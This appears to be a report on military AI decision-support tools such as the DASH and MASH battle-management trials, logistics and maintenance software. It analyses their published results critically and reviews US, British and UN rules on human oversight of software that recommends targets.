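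Having many options protects against errors that occur independently in each one. If each of ten options had an independent 30% chance of being unusable, all ten would fail only about six times in a million. But an omitted factor affects many options at once. Software that ignores cloud could put an infrared-guided weapon in every plan, and having more plans would not help.

The battle manager can reject a bad option by choosing another or by planning the strike without the software. But unless someone adds the weather to the software's inputs, it may propose the same weapon again for the next target. A good display would therefore let the battle manager add a constraint such as "no infrared-guided weapons below this cloud" and run the search again.

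### DASH-3 and the 97% figure

The third trial, in September 2025, required complete courses of action. For example, a bomber might be able to approach a target from several directions, each needing different support, such as refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences. Six companies and a military software team again built the tools. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that 97% of the best software's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and only 48% of those met that standard.

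The software considered risk, fuel, time, routes and which forces to combine. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that it produced plans in under a minute and was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes. They may come from different tools or problems.

The two trials are weak evidence of a trend from software making mistakes in July to beating people in September, because the task changed from choosing weapons to building whole plans. The quality figures also measure different things. DASH-2's result was a general comparison with human error rates, plus one tool's 70%, while DASH-3's 97% belongs to the best tool of the trial. Even if every tool had stayed the same, the best of several results would tend to be higher than a typical one.

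DASH-3 also doesn't show that developers had solved the weather problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. This may have tested whether a crew could adapt to a closure, but choosing a sensor that can see through the clouds over a target is a different task.

The operators' 48%, like the software's 97%, needs explanation. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems included protecting a disabled Navy ship and investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked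 under pressure, with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intent and tables of how well various missiles and jammers worked. People forgot or misremembered some of this in the rush. The best software did not, and that advantage would matter in war. However, the company behind the 97% tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The time taken to generate a plan does not include this preparation. A fairer comparison might have given the human crews a well-organised summary of the same documents, or included the hours developers spent preparing them in the software's time.

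The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. It has not published its criteria, the number of plans it graded or the other tools' scores, and it did not name the companies. It is also unclear whether the graders knew which plans came from software. The number of plans matters because 97% could mean 29 out of 30, and the tool's true rate could then be as low as about 83%. The gap between 97% and 48% is unlikely to be due to chance in a small sample, but it doesn't show how the software would compare with an experienced crew working on familiar problems.

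The operators' descriptions were more modest than the headline figure. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially a sceptic, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A plan can be judged viable and still need a lot of work. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

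### MASH and the other 2026 trial

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of those steps in an experiment called MASH, or Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the sequence. One tool recommends actions the crew could take against a target, a second ranks the forces that could carry out each action, and a third adds the support those forces would need throughout the mission. In each simulation, the three tools came from different teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

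| Trial | What the software did | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Recommended actions | Seven times as fast | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Errors on a par with people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Built courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
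| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and built courses of action | No figure | No figure |

Linking tools can compound their errors. If each of three tools gave a sound answer 90% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the final plan, only 73% of plans would be sound. At 97% each, the figure would be 91%. A person who could inspect the result of each step might catch a mistake before the next tool used it. But a crew that saw only the final list would have to think of any option the first tool had missed, such as watching a target instead of attacking it. The Air Force has described a single display for all the tools but has not explained whether operators could correct the intermediate results.

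The speed figure comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager. He said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. That is roughly eight to 12 minutes per task. It is probably a better guide to the whole job than DASH's eight seconds, because it covers the time a crew took to finish its work, not just the time a program took to produce a list. But it is one officer's estimate, and the crew had also gained a week's practice.

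The crews were also there to find faults. Henley reports that developers sat behind them and changed the software quickly, and that there were more and better plans in the second week. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. No viability figure comparable to DASH-3's has appeared.

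Ohlund also said that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a cyberattack or the use of a space system, and can only prepare the option for a commander who has that authority. Software could easily miss this limit, and a plan that treats such a capability as available might be held up for an hour awaiting permission that never comes. The planner would need to enter who must approve each action and how long approval usually takes, along with the aircraft's range and fuel.

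The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes a further DASH trial in July as a challenge to build tools that recommend actions and rapidly generate plans. A Space Force service member led the crew. According to Henley, in the same article, the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulations. This is a valuable test of supervision, because a plan that was lawful at the start could break the new rules an hour later. The developers and crews could see measurements of each run as it happened, but the Air Force has not published them or reported how many outdated plans the crews caught.

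### From DART to Thunderforge

Planning software has a longer record in logistics than in battle management. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, the US military used DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to plan how to move forces to the Middle East. Planners edited a list of units and cargo, with their origins, destinations and dates, and DART helped them test whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. If not, they changed the dates or transport and tried again.

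Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods. DARPA, which funded DART, said that this one application more than repaid its 30 years of investment in AI. The time saving is easy to believe, since reworking such a schedule by hand is slow, but the financial claim is DARPA's assessment of its own investment.

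Today's programs can draft more of the plan. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, supplies AI agents to planners at the US military's Pacific and European commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of material in Breaking Defense, reports that agents can build a scenario for a simulation in hours, a job that traditionally takes specialists weeks of coding. Planners could then test more variations of a plan, such as a closed port or a late fuel delivery, though the simulation would still not account for any limit left out of its scenario.

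According to the same summary, independent testing found that teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with results as good as or better than those of control groups. Mission analysis is the early part of planning, when staff work out what they have to achieve, what they know and what limits apply. Scale AI, a supplier of Thunderforge's software, uses the figure to advertise an e-book on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Neither page names the organisation that did the testing or explains how it judged quality.

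If the figure is right, a ten-hour job would take about six hours and 24 minutes. The saving is much smaller than the DASH trials reported, but it appears to cover a team's work on a whole stage of planning, including reading and discussion, which AI speeds up less than it does drafting options. The use of control groups is also a good sign. But the figure comes from a vendor's summary of an unnamed study, and readers would need to find the study before relying on the result.

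Shorter mission analysis could also leave staff with a weaker understanding of the plan, which timing the work would not reveal. Staff who work through the limits themselves learn why the plan uses the mountain road. If they only review an agent's analysis, they may not remember the bridge when the mountain road closes and they have to change the plan.

### Supply and movement in the Iran war

US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo around the world for the rest of the military. It began using the Maven Smart System in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025). When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command moved data scientists onto the floor of its operations centre, where staff could bring them problems directly. The data scientists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks and aimed to finish a first version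 of each within 24 hours, according to Vincent's *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026).

When the commander asked in the morning what had happened overnight, one of these tools took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements, including how many had been late. Four or five people had previously needed hours to do this. Another tool searched diplomatic cables for changes that could affect transport, such as a country restricting flights over its territory.

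Staff can check the count of late movements fairly easily by looking up the flights behind it, but they also need to know which schedule "late" refers to. A flight moved from Monday to Wednesday that arrives on Wednesday is on time by the new schedule and two days late by the old one. An omission from the summary of cables would be harder to catch and could lead a planner to route an aircraft through closed airspace. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, gave Vincent examples of time saved but no error rates.

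Samuelson's team took feedback and kept improving the tools, and staff still use some of them. A similar arrangement helped Maven's developers correct their detectors. Working this way also meant people relied on day-old software in wartime, with little time to test it. This seems a reasonable risk for a morning summary, because an officer who doubts a number can ask for the records.

General Randall Reed, who leads the command, told DefenseScoop (*Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify*, 2026) that it never plans around "a single point of success". During the war it sent aircraft through other airfields and spread out its fuel stores. Staff can state this principle as a hard limit, such as requiring that at least 600 tonnes a day still get through if any one port closes. Three ports that each handle 400 tonnes a day meet the limit,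 because losing one leaves 800. Ports that handle 900, 200 and 100 tonnes have the same total capacity, but losing the largest leaves only 300. Software that compared only total capacity would rate the two arrangements as equal.

Efficiency also makes logistics predictable, as Reed said at a conference in September. An enemy can study regular routes and precise deliveries and work out where to attack. Lawrence (2026), in *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, reports that Reed wants AI to randomise routes. Suppose convoys can take a four-hour road or a five-hour one, and the enemy can watch only one of them. Choosing by coin toss adds half an hour to the average trip compared with always taking the shorter road, but the enemy meets half the convoys instead of all of them.

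When software randomises convoy routes, a supervising officer who sees a convoy take the slower road can't tell from that one trip whether the software made a mistake or chose that road at random. The officer would have to look at many trips together to see whether the software was mixing the roads as instructed and whether each road met the limits on weight and risk. Overriding every slow route would make the convoys predictable again.

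Reed also warned that enemies could manipulate the algorithms, and listed scarce data and flawed synthetic data among the remaining problems. A false report that a bridge is closed could lead the software to send every convoy down a road where an ambush is waiting. Anyone reviewing the plan would then need information from outside the software to know to reject it, perhaps from a call to someone near the bridge.

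Other parts of the military are using or testing similar tools. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, soldiers used AI to help decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed (Wentling, 2024, *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief*). The Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" for supply across the Pacific region (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*).

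### Forecasting breakdowns

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it before it does. Planners also use its forecasts. For example, a convoy planner needs to know how many trucks will be running next week.

Staff can set the probability of failure at which a mechanic should act. If replacing a pump early costs $2,000 and a breakdown on the road costs $20,000, early replacement saves money on average when the chance of failure exceeds 10%, since 10% of $20,000 is $2,000. A lower threshold would suit a helicopter part whose failure could kill the crew, and a higher one might suit a truck when spare pumps are scarce and its next long journey is a week away. After inspecting the pump, a mechanic can reject the forecast and leave the pump in place, but should record the reason.

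The forecast is hard to check because once the mechanic replaces the pump, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. A workshop that replaced every flagged part might see few breakdowns and conclude that the software was accurate, even if most of the parts had years left in them. To find out, the workshop could test a sample of the parts it removed, or leave some flagged parts in place where a failure would be harmless and see how many broke.

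The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the military's predictive maintenance efforts in *Military Readiness* (2022). It found that the services had made limited progress since the Defense Department adopted a policy favouring predictive maintenance in 2002, and that they did not consistently track the results. Without those results, a commander can't tell whether a forecast deserves more trust than the old schedule of replacing parts after a fixed number of hours. The Air Force was still expanding its use of AI for predictive maintenance in 2026, according to *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026).

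### When a plan is easier to check than to make

A truck that has to visit 20 depots and return to base can do so in more than a billion billion different orders. Finding the shortest route is hard, but checking that a proposed route fits the fuel and time available only requires adding up 21 distances. Proving that no shorter route exists is also hard, though a commander rarely needs that proof, because a route that works and beats the staff's own best attempt is good enough to use.

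A separate program can do this checking better than a tired officer. It should read the limits and data from their original source, since a checker that uses the same faulty map as the planner will approve the same impossible route. The model checker in the Air Force's convoy tool similarly tests a plan against written rules before take-off.

No such program can find a limit that nobody has written down. Someone has to find it by imagining how the plan would be carried out. A driver who knows the district might remember the weak bridge at once, while an officer at headquarters could study the route for an hour without thinking of it. Similarly, someone who knows the infrared-guided weapon's sensor needs only a few seconds to reject the weapon, while someone who doesn't may never see the problem.

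In DASH-3, staff produced viable plans less than half the time, so they may not recognise a flawed plan from the software, particularly in a field they don't know. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop after DASH-2 that the trial had shown him options from other services but that he lacked the training to make full use of their systems. If a plan combines a ship, a satellite and two aircraft, sending each part to a specialist would make more sense than asking one battle manager to approve the whole.

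Checking a plan takes time, and the plan can go out of date in the meantime. Staff preparing a supply operation for next month can consult the driver, the engineer and the naval officer. A battle manager whose target is about to move may have to choose between the software's first option and a simpler plan they already understand.

The DASH organisers could measure this directly by planting errors in the software's plans, such as a closed airfield, an unsuitable sensor or a missing permission. They could then record how many errors each crew found and how long it took. Publishing the results would show how much of the 16 minutes the software really saves.

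## US Directive 3000.09 and the oversight of AI that only advises

US policy on autonomy in warfare regulates weapons closely but covers software that only advises, such as the DASH tools, in much less detail. The main policy is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

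### What the directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it, even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets that an operator has selected. An operator may select a whole group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but selecting any tank of a given model would be too broad.

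*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the word "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. The US government defended the word in a 2018 paper for UN talks, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every situation. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while the planners of a strike on a building may have months. But a standard this flexible is hard to violate. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has exercised some judgment, and the directive doesn't set a minimum review time or list evidence the officer must examine.

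The directive is more specific about design and training. The display must show what the operator has to do, what the system will do, and the system's status, and it must give operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. The Gettysburg's watch team lacked such a status report when the ship's IFF failed. The services must also test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and certify that its operators have had suitable training.

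Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and limits attacks to the time and area the commander intended. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

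Outsiders can't tell how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report stating that no weapon was known to have gone through one. When asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

### Software outside the definition

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. The table applies its definitions to some typical cases.

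| System | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and attacks the vehicles it finds | Yes, as an autonomous weapon | Yes, unless waived |
| A ship's defences that fire at incoming missiles unless the crew stops them | Yes, as a supervised autonomous weapon | No, because of an exemption for defending crewed ships and bases |
| A missile launcher with built-in software that points out targets for its operator to choose | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
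| An unarmed reconnaissance drone with a detector | No | No |
| A separate program that ranks targets for a commander | Probably not | No |

The third and fifth systems may do the same job. In the directive's glossary, the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon include identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators and ranking the selected ones. The rules on testing and displays therefore apply if a launcher's computer marks a truck. They may not apply if the same detector runs on an intelligence platform that sends the truck's coordinates to the launcher, although the officer sees the same box around the truck.

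The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services needed for self-sufficiency. Maven doesn't fit easily into any one weapon system, because a howitzer can fire without it and it supports many kinds of weapons. But a lawyer could still argue that targeting software is related equipment.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would usefully extend the directive's rules on testing, displays and training to such software. It wouldn't necessarily require senior review, because a system whose operator selects every target would still count as semi-autonomous. Review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would also be a poor fit for software that developers sometimes retrain overnight.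 It would be better to apply the testing and display rules to any program that recommends targets, and to require a new test after each substantial change.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reported that the update was still pending on 24 July. No revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or whether the new version will cover advisory software.

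Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision of Directive 3000.09 could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of using targets recommended by decision-support systems. One of his concerns was that an enemy might sabotage a hastily fielded system by tricking it into killing an ally's civilians, hoping that the ally would close its bases to US forces.

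In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Liang reports that relevant systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, give those people adequate data and record how they select targets. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses, which could provide some of the missing error rates. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems work as expected, though the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

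The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's summary lists a section on updating the policy for "Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", a title broad enough to cover advisory software. Over the summer, Liang thought the Senate's rules were not certain to win final passage.

### Other rules for advisory software

Under the law of armed conflict, commanders and other attackers have the same duties whether a person or software suggested the target. They must do everything feasible, given the time and information available, to verify that the target is military. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law doesn't specify how accurate a detector should be or what its display should show.

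Rules of engagement can be more exact. They are a commander's orders about when forces may fire, at what and with whose permission. They could, for example, forbid forces from attacking a target suggested by software until a second, independent source confirms it. Commanders can change these orders quickly and usually keep them secret, which is sensible during a war but makes them hard for outsiders to assess.

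The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and they cover advisory software as well as weapons. Under the "traceable" principle, staff should understand the technology well enough for their role and be able to audit its methods and data sources. A ranked list of targets would hardly meet that standard if users couldn't open the reports behind it. Under the "governable" principle, people must be able to switch off AI that behaves in unintended ways. The principles include no test of whether a particular program complies.

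The Pentagon's restraints on AI may not last in their present form. Liang writes that in January Hegseth ordered suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The Pentagon then took coercive action against Anthropic for refusing to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Neither safeguard would have stopped a model from recommending targets to an officer.

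NSPM-11 replaced a 2024 memorandum and its guidance, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which had barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The NGA's "machine-generated" label has a similar purpose. The new memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor its operation and results and correct it when necessary, but has no equivalent warning rule. It ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could include detailed rules for advisory software. Such rules could also come from the 2026 defence act, which requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI.

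The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the international document that deals most directly with advisory software. The United States launched it in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It explicitly covers decision-support systems and the software that combines reconnaissance data. States that endorse it agree that users need enough training to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But it isn't legally binding, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty.

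### A flight planner and a targeting aid

Someone also has to turn these general rules into requirements when the Pentagon buys a program. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software. They traced two hypothetical programs through the planning stage. One was a conventional flight planner, and the other was an AI targeting aid that combined camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to an operator.

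The flight planner uses aircraft performance, airspace restrictions and weather to find a route that saves fuel. A reviewer can check that the aircraft carries enough fuel, such as ten tonnes for a route that needs nine, and whether the route crosses closed airspace. The same inputs should produce the same route each time.

The targeting aid might report an 82% chance that an object is a rocket launcher. To use that figure, the operator has to know how often it was right in testing and whether today's conditions resemble the tests. Perhaps 82 of every 100 test objects with this score were launchers. In a district where farmers use an unfamiliar machine with a long raised arm, only 40 of every 100 might be launchers, yet the screen would still show 82%. The operator cannot tell from the score that the district is unusual and has to recognise this from other information.

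For each programme, Lugo and Davis graded the official guidance on data, testing, security, maintenance and human oversight as explicit, partial or absent. The guidance gave a workable basis for testing AI and delivering it in stages. But the AI-specific controls, including those for human oversight, were scattered across supplementary documents instead of being in the plans that a programme office has to write. Guidance was weak or missing on when to retrain a model and how to deal with a gradual fall in performance. Each office therefore has to decide these matters itself, and two offices buying similar targeting aids could give their operators very different protection.

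The study's list of principal documents omits Directive 3000.09, even though its hypothetical software aid recommends targets for a weapon. The omission is consistent with the uncertainty about whether the directive covers such software. The study graded written guidance, partly by its authors' own judgment, and didn't follow real programmes, so it can't show how often gaps in the guidance lead to bad software. Experienced staff may fill many of those gaps without being told to.

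The purchase of software and its supervision also depend on each other, as a rule for retraining shows. Suppose a programme office orders a new test whenever operators reject more than a quarter of a week's recommendations. The rule will reveal a detector that is getting worse if operators check carefully, but if they approve almost everything, the rejection rate will stay low and the office will see no reason for a test. The office would do better to have someone independently check a sample each week, including recommendations that operators approved.

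### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of required approval, including Ben Daniel and IAPS, argue that approval means little when the software has shaped the decision and the reviewer has only seconds to make it. Others, such as Kahn, think that training, testing and better procedures can make people effective supervisors. Both sides accept that people often rely too much on automation, but they disagree about how far armed forces can correct this and whether armed forces will keep committing the necessary time and staff once a war begins.

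Comparing the error rate before and after human approval can show whether approval reduces errors. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and ten are wrong. A reviewer who rejects eight of the wrong ones and five of the right ones leaves 87 targets, of which two are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to about 2%. Another reviewer rejects ten at random, typically one wrong and nine right. This leaves 90 targets with nine errors, so the rate is still 10%. The second reviewer only adds delay, despite rejecting nearly as many recommendations as the first.

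Approval also establishes who is responsible. NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable, and a named officer who must answer for a strike has a reason to be careful. But an officer who had 20 seconds to decide and no access to the evidence would be blamed for an error they had little chance of preventing. Responsibility should extend to the people who set the time limit and designed the display.

### What a mandatory checkpoint would cost

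In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a way to keep human approval from becoming a formality. They argue that the danger comes more from weak human engagement than from autonomy itself. Their model includes mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds, outputs that users can understand, and decision logs that others can audit. People would be more closely involved when the risk was high, and urgent operations could use more autonomy, with safeguards.

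The essay doesn't specify the thresholds or estimate how long the checks would take, but an invented example gives a rough idea of the time needed. Software recommends 1,000 targets a day, and two people spend ten minutes on each one that reaches a checkpoint. Checking every target would take 333 working hours a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If only the 10% of targets with old intelligence or civilian buildings nearby needed checking, the work would fall to 33 hours, or five people.

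The average does not show the delays in the busiest periods. Suppose 30 of those 100 difficult targets arrive at a steady pace during one hour, while two pairs of reviewers are on duty. Together the pairs can check 12 an hour, so the last target would clear the checkpoint 90 minutes after it arrived. A commander would have to keep reviewers in reserve or accept the delay.

A ninety-minute delay for a check makes little difference to a strike on a permanent building, such as the school at Minab. It is far too long when the target is a rocket launcher that will drive away in fifteen minutes, and even a ten-minute check would leave only five minutes for everything else. An incoming missile leaves no time for a check, so people would have to review the automatic mode's settings beforehand.

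The exception for urgent operations is the weakest part of the proposal, because officers under pressure can describe almost any target as urgent. The rules should define urgency by whether the target can move or attack soon, and the software should hold other targets until the check is complete.

The logs would take less time, because software can record which evidence a reviewer opened, how long they had it open, and what they decided without any work from the reviewer. Typing a reason for each decision might take 30 seconds, which adds up to more than eight hours for all 1,000 targets but only 50 minutes for the 100 difficult ones. Someone outside the unit who examines the logs can find out if it approved hundreds of targets without opening any evidence, though the logs can't prove that reviewers read what they opened.

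### British policy and the UN talks

British policy is organized around AI rather than weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets out ethical principles for AI throughout defence, so they clearly apply to a program that only recommends targets. Under one principle, the relevant people must understand a system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways to make this possible. In November 2024 the ministry added a more detailed directive, JSP 936, for the teams that develop and use AI.

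This avoids the American problem of deciding whether software belongs to a weapon system, but the British statement is also vague. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which could mean supervision during the attack or limits set beforehand. That phrase leaves officials about as much discretion as the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

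Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. In November 2026 they decided to start drafting rules, but they still disagree about whether to make them legally binding, which the United States and Russia have resisted. If the rules cover only weapons that select and attack targets on their own, they won't apply to a system like Lavender as long as an officer approves each name.
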